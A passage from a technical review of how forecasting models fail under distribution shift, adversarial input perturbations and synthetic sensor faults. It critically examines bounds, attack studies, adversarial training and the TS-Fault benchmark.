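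The researchers distinguish this problem from cases in which the training data are misleading. If copies of a model trained from different starting points fail in different ways, the data didn't determine how the model should behave on those inputs. If all the copies fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the data or the type of model.

### How different models extrapolate

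Far from the training data, the forecast depends largely on the type of model. In a hypothetical region, electricity demand averages 700 MW and reached 1,000 MW on the coldest day in the data, at −20 °C. If actual demand rises by 20 MW for each further degree of cold, it would be 1,300 MW at −35 °C.

| Model | Behaviour beyond the data | Forecast at −35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line | 1,150 MW if its last slope is 10 MW per degree; 1,450 MW if it is 30 |
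| Decision trees | Repeat the value for the coldest training days | About 1,000 MW |
| Gaussian process | Returns towards the average | As low as 700 MW, with a wide error band |

A ReLU network consists of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces, and far enough out in any direction it follows a single piece. If the network predicts power consumption from temperature, only a few very cold days determine the slope at the cold edge of the data. If that slope is wrong, the resulting prediction error grows with every degree beyond the edge. The slope could also change again out there, where there are no examples to correct it.

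An LSTM with a linear output layer can't produce a forecast above a fixed limit, however extreme the input, because each value in the internal state it passes on lies between −1 and 1. This prevents absurdly large forecasts, but forecasts may also level off when demand keeps rising.

A Gaussian process models the unknown relation as random, with similar outcomes for nearby inputs. Under the usual assumptions about similarity, distant examples add almost no information, so far from the training data the forecast returns to the average and the stated uncertainty grows. Here its central forecast is the worst of the three, but its wide error band shows that the forecast is unreliable.

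Extrapolation of this kind explains errors on inputs far from the training data, but it has little to do with errors caused by a small change that leaves the input well within the training data's range and usual combinations of values.

### When the relation itself changes

After a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the error of a perfect model of the old relation depends on how far the relation has moved. Let $g_P(x)$ be the average outcome for input $x$ under the training distribution and $g_Q(x)$ the average under the new one. A model that equals $g_P$ has an expected squared error under the new distribution of

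$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(g_P(x) - g_Q(x))^2\big] + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is the variation in outcomes that no model could predict from $x$. If a lockdown lowers demand from 50 GW to 45 GW on days that look the same to the model, the forecast is 5 GW too high on those days. The Lipschitz constant has no bearing on this error, because the input hasn't moved.

Often the inputs don't record the cause of the change. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, point out that a window of past values may not contain enough information to determine the future. They look for patterns in other series whose relation to the target stayed stable throughout the training period. This can remove relations that held only briefly, but a relation that held for ten years may still break down in the eleventh.

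Forecasters can train on recent data only, but then they have fewer examples. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, analysed this choice for stock returns. They proved that, up to constant factors, the avoidable part of a model's squared error is at most the sum of

- the error of the best model of the chosen type,
- a cost of limited data, which falls as the training period gets longer and is higher for more flexible models, and
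- a cost of stale data, which depends on the largest difference between the present distribution and any in the training period.

They measure that difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the probability of a large daily fall was 2% in the old data and is 10% now, the distance is at least 0.08.

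Capponi and colleagues also proved that if all the available data are stale, coming from distributions at a distance $V$ from the present one, every training method has a worst-case error proportional to $V$. A larger model or a longer record doesn't remove this error.

Their data on 17 US industries fit this analysis. They compared a linear model trained on the latest 64 months with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the whole record. During the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, the linear model did better than the random forest in more than half of the industries. The random forest could represent more complicated relations, but much of its training data came from other economic conditions.

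### Confidence in wrong predictions

The networks that Mode and Hoque attacked return a single number with no estimate of its error. Classifiers give a probability for each category, which people often read as confidence. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network on 89.4% of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, also misclassified many of the altered digits (55.4%), but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Given images of random noise, the near-linear network gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases, while the RBF network never did. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, because they don't recognise a digit that differs much from the stored points.

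A forecaster can add an error band based on past errors, for example ±1 kW if 95% of the test errors were smaller than that. The band's width depends on the conditions in which those errors occurred. In the first weeks of the French lockdown, a band based on earlier errors would have been about five times too narrow.

More elaborate methods solve only part of the problem. Once a Gaussian process's settings are fixed, its error band depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the outcomes, so it widens in record cold but not on a lockdown day when the inputs look ordinary. Another method is to train several models and check whether they agree. On average, pairs of the 50 image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test images and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But models can agree on a wrong answer. For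 example, a hundred tree-based models trained on the same historical data would all forecast too little demand for a record peak.

### The Ben-David bound

Since test scores and stated confidence can both mislead, it would be useful to have a mathematical limit on the error after a shift. The best-known result is by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, from 2010. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether demand will exceed a warning level. Write $\text{err}_P(h)$ for the share of wrong predictions that a model $h$ makes under the training distribution $P$, and $\text{err}_Q(h)$ for its share under the new distribution $Q$. For every model $h$ in a family $H$,

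$$\text{err}_Q(h) \le \text{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The term $\text{err}_P(h)$ is the ordinary error, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)$ measures how different the two sets of inputs are, based on how often models in $H$ disagree with each other on them. Each pair of models has one disagreement rate under $P$ and another under $Q$. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the training inputs and 45% of the new ones, half the divergence is at least 40 percentage points.

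Finally, $\lambda$ is the smallest total error across $P$ and $Q$ that any single model in the family can achieve. It is large if the same inputs have different correct answers under the two distributions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the proof, which compares $h$ with the model $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. Under $Q$, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement under $Q$ is at most the rate under $P$ plus half the divergence. Under $P$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

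For someone who wants a guarantee before using a model, the bound has serious drawbacks:

- Calculating $\lambda$ requires outcomes from the new distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that it usually takes at least some labelled data from there. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models to new kinds of text, says that people assume the term is small and in practice ignore it. But $\lambda$ is the term that reflects a changed relation, so ignoring it leaves out cases like the lockdown.
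- Estimating the divergence requires inputs from the new distribution, which a forecaster doesn't have in advance. It also requires a search over all pairs of models, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as hard to do in practice. A very flexible family will contain some pair that agrees on nearly all the old inputs and disagrees on nearly all the new ones, which pushes the limit towards 100%.
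- The bound concerns an average. Even a limit of 2% would allow a disastrous error in a particular hour.

In the example with the 40-point gap, a model with a test error of 3% would have an error limit of at least 43% plus $\lambda$, compared with an error of 50% for tossing a coin.

Even a better proof could not remove the need for information about the new conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes two possible futures that are consistent with the same training data but require different predictions for some inputs. A model trained only on those data makes the same predictions in both futures, so it must be wrong in at least one.

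### What recent theory assumes about the future

Bounds for forecasting avoid this problem by assuming something about how the future will differ from the past. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed and only the inputs shift. *PAMod* (2026) lets the level and spread of a series change, but only in a repeating cycle, such as the hours of the day. *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) assumes that the distribution eventually stabilizes. These assumptions can be sensible in ordinary seasons, but the French lockdown violated the first two, and the third helps little during an upheaval.

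Other bounds allow for general change, but they include unknown quantities. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such bounds depend on how quickly the dependence between observations fades, which is difficult to estimate, and that their constants are loose when conditions change.

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, take another approach and treat a shift as a disturbance of limited size added to the inputs. If $\alpha$ limits the size of the disturbance over the whole window, the expected loss changes by at most

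$$K\left(\beta + G\sqrt{\tau+1}\;\gamma\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the greatest amplification of a disturbance on its way to the network's internal state, and $G$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layer that turns the last $\tau + 1$ states into a forecast. $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and $\beta$ is a limit on how far the true outcomes move. The formula combines steepness with changes in the outcomes and can be used without listing possible future distributions. A similar limit holds for the squared error, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

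Researchers calculated a limit on a model's loss when its inputs are disturbed, and tested it on an LSTM that forecasts the electricity use of a building in California. As the largest disturbance to a reading grew from 0.08 to 2.55 kW, the increase in RMSE grew from 0.05 to 2.7 kW, and the loss never exceeded the limit. Another calculated limit stopped applying when the disturbance reached about 0.35 kW.

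However, much of the added error comes from the design of the test. The researchers disturbed the future readings as well as the past ones, and no model can predict random noise in the outcome. They also calculated $\gamma$ from a linear approximation to the network, so the limit is proved only for the approximation. They call their harshest disturbance a worst case, but its signs were random, and by the adding-up argument, random signs cause far less error than deliberately chosen ones.

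Engineers can also measure how much change a model can withstand without forecasting what the change will be. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) calculate the smallest change to a data set that would raise a model's average error to a chosen level. The change can alter the inputs, how common each example is, or both. An engineer choosing between two models with equal test scores could prefer the one that needs a larger change to reach that error. However, the version they develop doesn't alter the recorded outcomes, and the size of the smallest harmful change doesn't show how likely such a change is.

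## What have later attacks on forecasting models shown?

The attacker in Mode and Hoque's experiment could read the model's parameters, look up the true outcomes and put a different false value in every window. Later researchers removed some of these advantages, and one group measured trading losses as well as forecast errors. In the only direct comparison, limiting the attacker to one false value per reading prevented most of the damage. The effects of the other limits are harder to judge, often because the published figures lack a suitable baseline.

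### Losses on a trading strategy

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked a type of model that Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. An LSTM outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next value. The model then draws a random value from the distribution they define and uses it as the next input. Repeating this produces one possible future, and generating many futures gives a probability for each outcome. The attacker knew the whole model and could alter every past value, within a limit on the total size of the change.

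The stock-market test used companies in the S&P 500 index between 1990 and 2000, with ten-day forecasts made from the previous 241 daily prices. A simulated trader bought the ten shares with the highest forecast gain and bet against the ten with the lowest. On clean data this earned about 1% over ten days. The attack could turn the gain into a loss with a total change of 0.016, enough to alter one price by 1.6% or 100 prices by 0.16% each. These changes are small, since many shares move by more than 1% on an ordinary day.

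This is much better evidence of "costly" predictions than a rise in RMSE. But the attack relied on knowing the actual returns of hundreds of companies over the next ten days, which is implausible for a real attacker. It aimed each share's false forecast at the opposite side of the average from its actual return.

In another test on the same shares, the attacker didn't need that foresight. The model rated each share as "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", and the attacker tried to change the rating to one chosen in advance. Roughly 80% of the attempts succeeded with a total change of 0.1, or about 0.64% in each of the 241 prices.

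Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked forecasts for 370 electricity customers, made for the next 24 hours from the previous week's readings. The attacker tried to raise or lower the model's own forecast for the 18th hour by half, so again didn't need to know the outcome. A total change of 0.8 to the readings, or about 6% in every hour if spread evenly, lowered the 18th-hour forecast by a median of 20% or raised it by about 15%. The lowered forecasts stayed close to the originals for the first few hours and then dropped below them, as one would expect when each output becomes the next input. Because these errors all have the same sign, they wouldn't cancel out across customers.

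### Pushing a forecast in a chosen direction

In *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023) again used the household's meter records and Google share prices, this time from 2017 to 2022. The attacker had full access to their LSTM networks. One attack pushed all the forecasts up or down. Another kept them below a ceiling, which could hide a coming peak in demand, and a third did either only during a chosen period. The first attack aimed for double the model's own forecast or for zero, without using the true outcome. A perturbation limit of 0.1 on normalised data was enough to shift the forecasts visibly in the intended direction. FGSM worked poorly for the ceiling attack because its single large step pushed the forecasts down instead of just cutting off the peaks.

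They argue that such attacks are hard to detect because the resulting forecast errors look more like ordinary ones. They measure this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of errors have the same distribution and 1 if the sets don't overlap. On the household data, an attack that maximised the error scored 1.0, while one that raised the forecasts during a chosen period scored about 0.15. However, the second attack altered only about 50 of 250 forecasts, so its score could hardly have exceeded 0.2 however crude the changes were. An attack that raised all the forecasts scored 0.70. Checking the inputs looks more promising, because over longer stretches Govindarajulu and colleagues found rapid fluctuations in the perturbed readings that a simple frequency check could pick up.

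A trader may care more about the slope of a forecast than its level. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a network that forecasts the next 20 days of a share price from the previous 100. The network was trained on data from 360 companies, and its average error on other companies' shares was 3.48%. The attacks could double the slope of the forecast. They also reduced the accuracy of a second network, meant to tell real price histories from altered ones, to 57%. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the histories were real.

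This attacker only has to choose "up" or "down", without knowing future prices, but needs full access to the model. Luszczynski suggests that malware in the forecasting software could provide that access. But anyone who controls the software could also replace the forecast itself, so altering the inputs would make sense only if that were harder to notice.

Linbo Liu and colleagues showed in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) that an attacker can make the forecast of one series worse without changing that series. If the model forecasts many series together, the attacker can instead change a few past values in a small number of the others. Securing an important customer's electricity meter is therefore not enough to protect that customer's forecast if the forecast also depends on the neighbours' meters.

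### One false value per reading

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, tested an attack on four networks that forecast 96 hours from the previous 96, using hourly data from electricity transformers, electricity customers and road traffic. The attacker knew the model and the true outcomes, and could change each reading by at most 10%. A reading that appeared in several overlapping input windows had to have the same false value in all of them, as it would if someone tampered with the meter.

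The older attacks were also run without the limit against one network, TimesNet, on the traffic data. The table gives the rise in MSE. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a version of BIM that starts from a random point within the budget.

| Attack | Different false values in different windows | One false value per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Su and colleagues | – | 15.5% |

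To make FGSM and PGD obey the limit, the researchers picked one of the conflicting false values at random for each reading, which removed most of the attack's effect. Their own method chooses one change for each reading, based on how that reading affects the error in all the windows that contain it. It restored some of the lost effect, but far from all of it. Unrestricted FGSM raised RMSE, the measure Mode and Hoque used, by 36%, while the best consistent attack raised it by 7.5%.

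That comparison covers a single network and data set. Across all four networks, the consistent attack raised the MSE by an average of 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on electricity and 9.5% on traffic, or very roughly 5%, 12% and 5% in RMSE. The rise was well above average for one network, iTransformer, whose MSE increased by 55.6% on the electricity data. When the attacker computed the perturbations for one network and used them on another, the average rise in MSE was only 2.1% to 8.0%.

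Even these figures depend on knowing future data. Su and colleagues chose the false value for each reading using every window that contains the reading. The last of those windows ends 95 hours later, and its forecast covers another 96 hours. Someone tampering with a meter would therefore need to know the next 191 hours of data, almost eight days, to choose false values this way. A live attacker using this method would have to guess those data and would probably do less damage.

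### Attacks in real time

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model but only a recent stretch of readings, and let the attacker alter fewer than 10% of the time steps. Their main result is a factor of up to 2.17 for the household data and 2.42 for 25 houses in Austin, Texas.

These factors compare the errors under two attacks and aren't increases over the error on clean data. On the household data, the RMSE was 0.280 under the selective version of BIM and 0.129 under a version that altered every time step, a ratio of 2.17. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't give the error on clean data, so readers can't tell from these numbers how much error either attack added.

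The comparison between the attacks is doubtful too. The household figures for the non-selective FGSM and BIM attacks match those in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* to three decimal places. That study used an LSTM to forecast daily averages, whereas Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues used a CNN on minute-by-minute readings. If the figures were copied from that study, the attacks being compared were tested on different networks and tasks.

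The selective figure also averages only over the attacked time steps, and the method attacked when the model's error band was unusually wide. A wide band normally indicates uncertainty, although the paper treats it as a sign of confidence. Forecasts at those steps are likely to have large errors even without an attack. The paper also doesn't explain how a real-time attacker would get the true next reading, which FGSM and BIM ordinarily use. Restricting the attacker to recent data may well reduce the damage a great deal, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

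### Staying below an alarm

A real attacker may worry less about the size of a change than about getting caught. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) therefore allowed changes of any size that did not set off an alarm. The forecaster was a state-space model, a network that updates an internal state over time using mostly linear rules. It forecast one large customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours of data. The attacker knew the forecaster, the alarm and its threshold.

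Of the two alarms tested, the simpler one compared incoming readings with earlier forecasts and gave two or three false alarms a year. The other used an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them, and sounded when the reconstruction was poor. It gave four or five false alarms a month.

The forecaster's average absolute error was about 46 kW on clean data. Attacks that evaded the simpler alarm raised it to 108 kW, and those that evaded the autoencoder raised it to 225 kW, even though the researchers had already retrained the forecaster to resist attacks.

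Anand and Pappas nevertheless conclude that the autoencoder gives stronger protection, because the attacker caused less error per unit of perturbation (0.35 against 0.46). They use the same ratio to claim a 10% improvement over ordinary adversarial training. But an attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation small as long as it doesn't trigger the alarm. An operator would care about the error itself and the number of false alarms, and the simpler alarm did better on both.

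They also tested an attacker who had no access to the forecaster and rescaled the whole input window, using the true future values to choose the scale. On data about traffic, river flow and births, this caused between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much error as a gradient attack with full access. The gradient attack evidently failed to find much more damaging perturbations, perhaps because it stopped at the first step that would have triggered the alarm. Rescaling works because a nearly linear forecaster scales its output along with its input. A rule that repeats the last reading would do the same.

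For a simplified, fully linear version of the model, Anand and Pappas worked out the worst case exactly. The forecasts are then $\hat{y} = Hu$, where $u$ is the input window and $H$ is a matrix. A perturbation $\delta$ of length 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can move the forecasts by at most

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le 1} \lVert H\delta\rVert_2 = \sigma_{\max}(H)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(H)$, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which $H$ stretches any vector. If the model feeds its outputs back in and amplifies them at each step, this factor can grow exponentially with the forecast horizon. For example, an amplification of 10% per step multiplies a disturbance by about 3 after 12 steps and by 97 after 48. A designer can reduce the danger by keeping the amplification below 1, although a model of a quantity that really does grow may need more.

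### Does adversarial training help?

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the modeller adds perturbed inputs, paired with the correct outcomes, to the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* reports that it cut the RMSE on the household data by 72.41%. The paper doesn't give the calculation, but its results reproduce the figure exactly:

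$$1 - \frac{0.0802}{0.2907} = 72.41\%$$

The 0.2907 is the undefended network's RMSE under BIM, averaged over five budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, while the 0.0802 is the defended network's RMSE on clean data. The reported reduction therefore compares an undefended network under attack with a defended network that is not under attack. On perturbed data, the defended network's RMSE was 0.0949, a reduction of about 67% from 0.2907.

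That is still a large improvement, and the training changed the error on clean data only slightly. The undefended network had a clean RMSE of 0.0764. Training on BIM examples raised it by 5%, to 0.0802, while training on FGSM examples left it almost unchanged at 0.0761.

A bigger problem is that the researchers report no test against an attacker who knew of the defence and computed new perturbations for the retrained network. Perturbations computed for the original network may fail simply because retraining changed the parameters. In Su and colleagues' experiment, unrestricted FGSM perturbations that raised TimesNet's MSE by 86% changed the MSE of three other networks by between −3% and +2%. Perturbations transferred better between Mode and Hoque's networks, so the size of this effect varies. Without a fresh attack on the defended network, it is impossible to tell how much of the 67% reflects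 resistance to attack and how much reflects the change in parameters.

The same paper reports a 94.81% cut for a network that predicts when hard disks will fail, but adversarial training also lowered this network's RMSE on clean data from 0.0715 to 0.0129. The extra training had evidently improved the model in general, so much of the reported benefit would have appeared without any attack.

Anand and Pappas assume an attacker who knows the forecaster in use, and the gains they found from adversarial training are much smaller. For the household-scale question of how much it helped on electricity data there is no answer, because they give no attacked error for the original model. They do give average absolute errors before and after training for three other data sets, with the autoencoder as the alarm:

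| Data | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

On the traffic data, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 5% but raised the error without an attack by 6%. The river-flow forecasts improved both with and without an attack, but the error added by the attack rose from 1.4 to 2.8. On the births data, the attack made almost no difference before or after the training. In these tests, adversarial training often improved the forecasts but seldom made the model much harder to attack.

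### Randomised smoothing

Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial training, along with randomised smoothing. In randomised smoothing, the forecaster adds different random noise to many copies of the input window and averages the resulting forecasts. An attacker can then gain little from a narrow spike in the model's output, because most of the noisy copies fall outside it.

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical limit. Suppose that the original forecasts always lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A perturbation $\delta$ can then change the averaged forecast by at most

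$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

This holds, apart from a small error from averaging a finite number of copies, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the attacker changes one reading by 0.1, the forecast can move by at most 0.2.

The limit is far less useful if the attacker can change every input. Changing all 98 inputs of a household forecast by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 0.99 and raises the limit to about 2, twice the whole range of possible forecasts. Bringing the limit back to 0.2 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2, enough to drown out the readings. The guarantee therefore suits attacks on a few readings, like those of Liu and colleagues, much better than attacks like Mode and Hoque's.

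Smoothing doesn't change a linear model's forecast, because the noise averages out. It therefore can't prevent errors that come from many small changes adding up. On clean data, the averaging reduces accuracy most where the true relation is steep, because it blurs real jumps in demand as well as spurious spikes.

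## Do forecasts fail when nobody is choosing the perturbation?

Yes, but how badly they fail depends mainly on the size of the fault. When researchers added moderate noise, drift or gaps to the input, the error of most forecasting models rose by 5% to 100%. In the broadest test so far, average errors rose several hundredfold for some models, but the changes were enormous and the scoring penalised models for following them.

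### Four kinds of fault

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on six data sets. Four contain electricity transformer readings, one contains 321 electricity consumption series and one contains weather measurements. Each model forecast the next 96 time steps from the previous 336, once using the clean history and once using a faulty copy, so any difference in error comes from the fault. The study tested four kinds of fault at five levels of severity, with 20 pairs of clean and faulty windows for each combination on each data set.

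- A time-warped shock is a brief burst of false readings that also arrives at the wrong time. For example, a sensor spikes for a few minutes and a buffer then delivers those readings late or stretched out.
- A dependency fracture breaks the usual relation between series that normally move together. On a cold evening, demand in two neighbouring districts should rise at the same time, but the altered data show one rising late and the other falling. Each series still looks plausible by itself.
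- A regime change with missing data gives the series a new level, trend and daily cycle, and removes blocks of readings around the switch. The model for this is a power grid that enters emergency operation while its monitoring system drops data.
- A cascading sensor failure starts with one sensor that drifts, sticks or hits its upper limit. The error then spreads to related series after a delay, and some of their readings disappear.

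All the faults are synthetic. There are no financial data, although Zhao and colleagues give market shocks as an example of a dependency fracture.

The faults were also partly chosen, because TS-Fault puts each one in a part of the history that forecasts are likely to depend on. It looks for stretches that are volatile, close to a peak or trough, or near a change in pattern, and it checks how much a reference model's forecast moves when it hides that stretch. Faults placed this way should do more damage than faults at random times, although TS-Fault doesn't compute the most harmful direction the way an attacker would.

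### Which faults did the damage?

The table shows the results for seven of the models. N-BEATS is a network of fully connected layers, and iTransformer is a network that learns how much weight to give each series when forecasting the others. The last four columns give the median rise in MSE.

| Model | MSE, clean | Mean MSE, faulty | Shock | Fracture | Regime change | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
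| Repeat last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 3% | 0% | 69,000% | 5,800% |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 2% | 0% | 45,800% | 4,900% |

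Shocks and fractures raised the median error by at most 18% for any of the 21 models, probably partly because these faults seldom touched the end of the history. The rule that repeats the last value had a median rise of zero, so the last reading must have been practically unchanged in at least half of the tests. A brief fault just before the forecast could raise the error much more.

Zhao and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the MSE grows at least tenfold, which means the RMSE grows to at least about 3.2 times its original size. Regime changes and cascades caused all 884 of these failures, each counted for one model on one data set at one severity. Regime changes caused catastrophic failures in 537 tests, or 86% of the tests of that fault, and cascades caused them in 347, or 56% of the cascade tests.

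The errors grew most for Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai, which are pretrained forecasting models. They learn from a large collection of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. Averaged over the data sets, the faults multiplied their MSEs by 555, 513 and 366 respectively. On clean data, TimesFM had the second-lowest MSE of the 21 models, while Chronos came 11th and Moirai 13th. The researchers call all three "top-tier" on clean data, which fits TimesFM much better than the others, although Chronos came fifth by average absolute error.

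### How large were the changes?

When a fault shifts the last reading, the rule that repeats the last value shifts its forecast by exactly the same amount. The growth in that rule's error therefore gives an estimate of the size of the faults.

Its MSE was 1.24 on clean data and 129.5 on average over the four kinds of fault. If shocks and fractures left its error unchanged, the other two faults must have produced an average MSE of about 258. Subtracting the ordinary error and taking the square root gives the typical displacement:

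$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 129.5 - 2 \times 1.24}{2} - 1.24} \approx 16$$

Researchers normally rescale these data sets so that each series has a standard deviation of about 1, and the errors on clean data are consistent with that. On that assumption, regime changes and cascades moved the last reading by about 16 standard deviations, with shifts of about 5 at the mildest severity and 24 at the worst. For an outdoor temperature with a standard deviation of 8 °C, the mildest and worst shifts would be roughly 40 °C and 190 °C.

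Many readings moved less than these figures, which are root mean squares and so give extra weight to the largest displacements. But even the mildest level is a large perturbation, and a simple check for impossible values would catch many of the worst cases. The regime changes are so large partly because they can add a new slope to the series. The distortion then grows with every step after the switch, so it is greatest at the end of the history, which usually matters most for the forecast.

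Under faults, the pretrained models' MSEs were 18% to 28% higher than that of the last-value rule, so their RMSEs were only 9% to 13% higher. Most of the large increase in their errors therefore also occurred with the last-value rule, which involves no learning. The rest could come from the models continuing the false trend, whereas the rule only repeats the false level.

### A broken sensor or a real change?

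TS-Fault alters the history but always compares the forecast with the original future. That is the right test for a broken sensor, because a false reading doesn't change what happens next, but not for a real regime change, which would change the future too.

Suppose a factory closes and a town's electricity demand falls from 50 to 40 MW for good. After a few days of readings near 40 MW, a sensible model forecasts 40 MW. TS-Fault would still score that forecast against a future of 50 MW, so it would be 10 MW off, while a model that kept forecasting 50 MW would look perfect. The cascades have a similar flaw. They are meant to represent faults that alter the real state of the system, such as a faulty thermometer that makes an air conditioner overcool a building. But the forecast is scored against a future in which the building was never overcooled.

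Models that react little to recent data therefore score better. A model that always forecast the long-run average would have a perfect robustness score, because no fault could change its output. The LSTM does respond to its inputs, but the limits on its internal state keep an absurd input from moving its forecast very far. This is an advantage when a sensor is broken, but it would be a weakness after a lasting change in demand, because the forecast would be slow to adjust.

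Many newer models are built to follow changes in level. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, explain this with a short proof about models that rescale each window before forecasting. Write $m$ for the mean of the window $x$ and $s$ for its standard deviation. The forecast is

$$f(x) = s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right) + m$$

where $g$ is the network. Adding a constant $b$ to every reading raises $m$ by $b$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. The network's input, $(x-m)/s$, is the same as before, so the forecast rises by exactly $b$. If the true future also rises by $b$, the error doesn't change at all. If a faulty sensor caused the rise, the whole of $b$ is added to the forecast.

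Bishi and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. TS-Fault changes only part of the window, so the proof doesn't give the exact error there, but it suggests why models that rescale each window would do so badly in that test.

They also tested the two models on real changes in traffic at 1,248 road sensors. In each of three data sets, they compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one group of locations with the rest. In seven of these nine comparisons, the forecasts were at least as accurate under the changed conditions, partly because quiet roads are easier to predict. The largest increase in average absolute error was 29%, for Chronos-2 on weekends in one data set.

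Almost all of that increase came from Saturdays, when the error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% on Sundays. The history given to the model covered a little over five days, so for a Saturday forecast it was mostly weekday traffic and did not include the previous Saturday. This is a likely cause, since the models had no calendar data to identify the weekend. A simple table of historical averages beat both pretrained models on those weekends.

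Those weekends also involved the smallest shift in that data set, measured by the average distance the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The largest shift, to off-peak hours, improved the forecasts. A model that rescales each window can therefore tolerate a large change in level but forecast much worse after a modest change in the daily pattern.

A broken sensor and a real change can produce the same history but different futures. No model can forecast both correctly from that history alone, so reducing the error in one case tends to increase it in the other. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor or a record of maintenance work.

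### Does accuracy make a model fragile?

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on clean data and by robustness, and found that the more accurate models tended to be less robust. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.544, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and −1 that one reversed the other. They conclude that choosing the most accurate model can be worse than choosing at random if regime changes or cascading faults are common.

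However, the robustness ranking uses the percentage rise in error, which is larger for a more accurate model when the same amount of error is added. If a fault adds 1 to the MSE, the error of a model that started at 0.5 rises by 200% and that of a model that started at 1 rises by 100%, even though the first model is still more accurate.

The median rise in error is also a poor measure of how a model copes with a typical severe fault. Half of the tests were shocks and fractures, which barely raised the error, and half were regime changes and cascades, which usually raised it a great deal, so the median falls near the boundary between the two halves. That would explain why the last-value rule ranks fourth for robustness although its average MSE under faults was about 100 times its clean MSE. Moirai, which had one of the three largest rises in average error, ranks tenth.

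The ranking of the 21 models by average MSE under faults has a correlation of only about 0.05 with their accuracy on clean data. Clean accuracy is therefore practically no help in predicting which model will do best under these faults, but there is no sign that it is harmful. N-BEATS had the lowest error on clean data and the fourth-lowest under faults.

For shocks and fractures taken separately, the models ranked almost the same on clean and faulty data, with correlations of 0.925 for shocks and 0.952 for fractures. Someone worried only about brief faults could choose the model most accurate on clean data.

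### Faults of a known size

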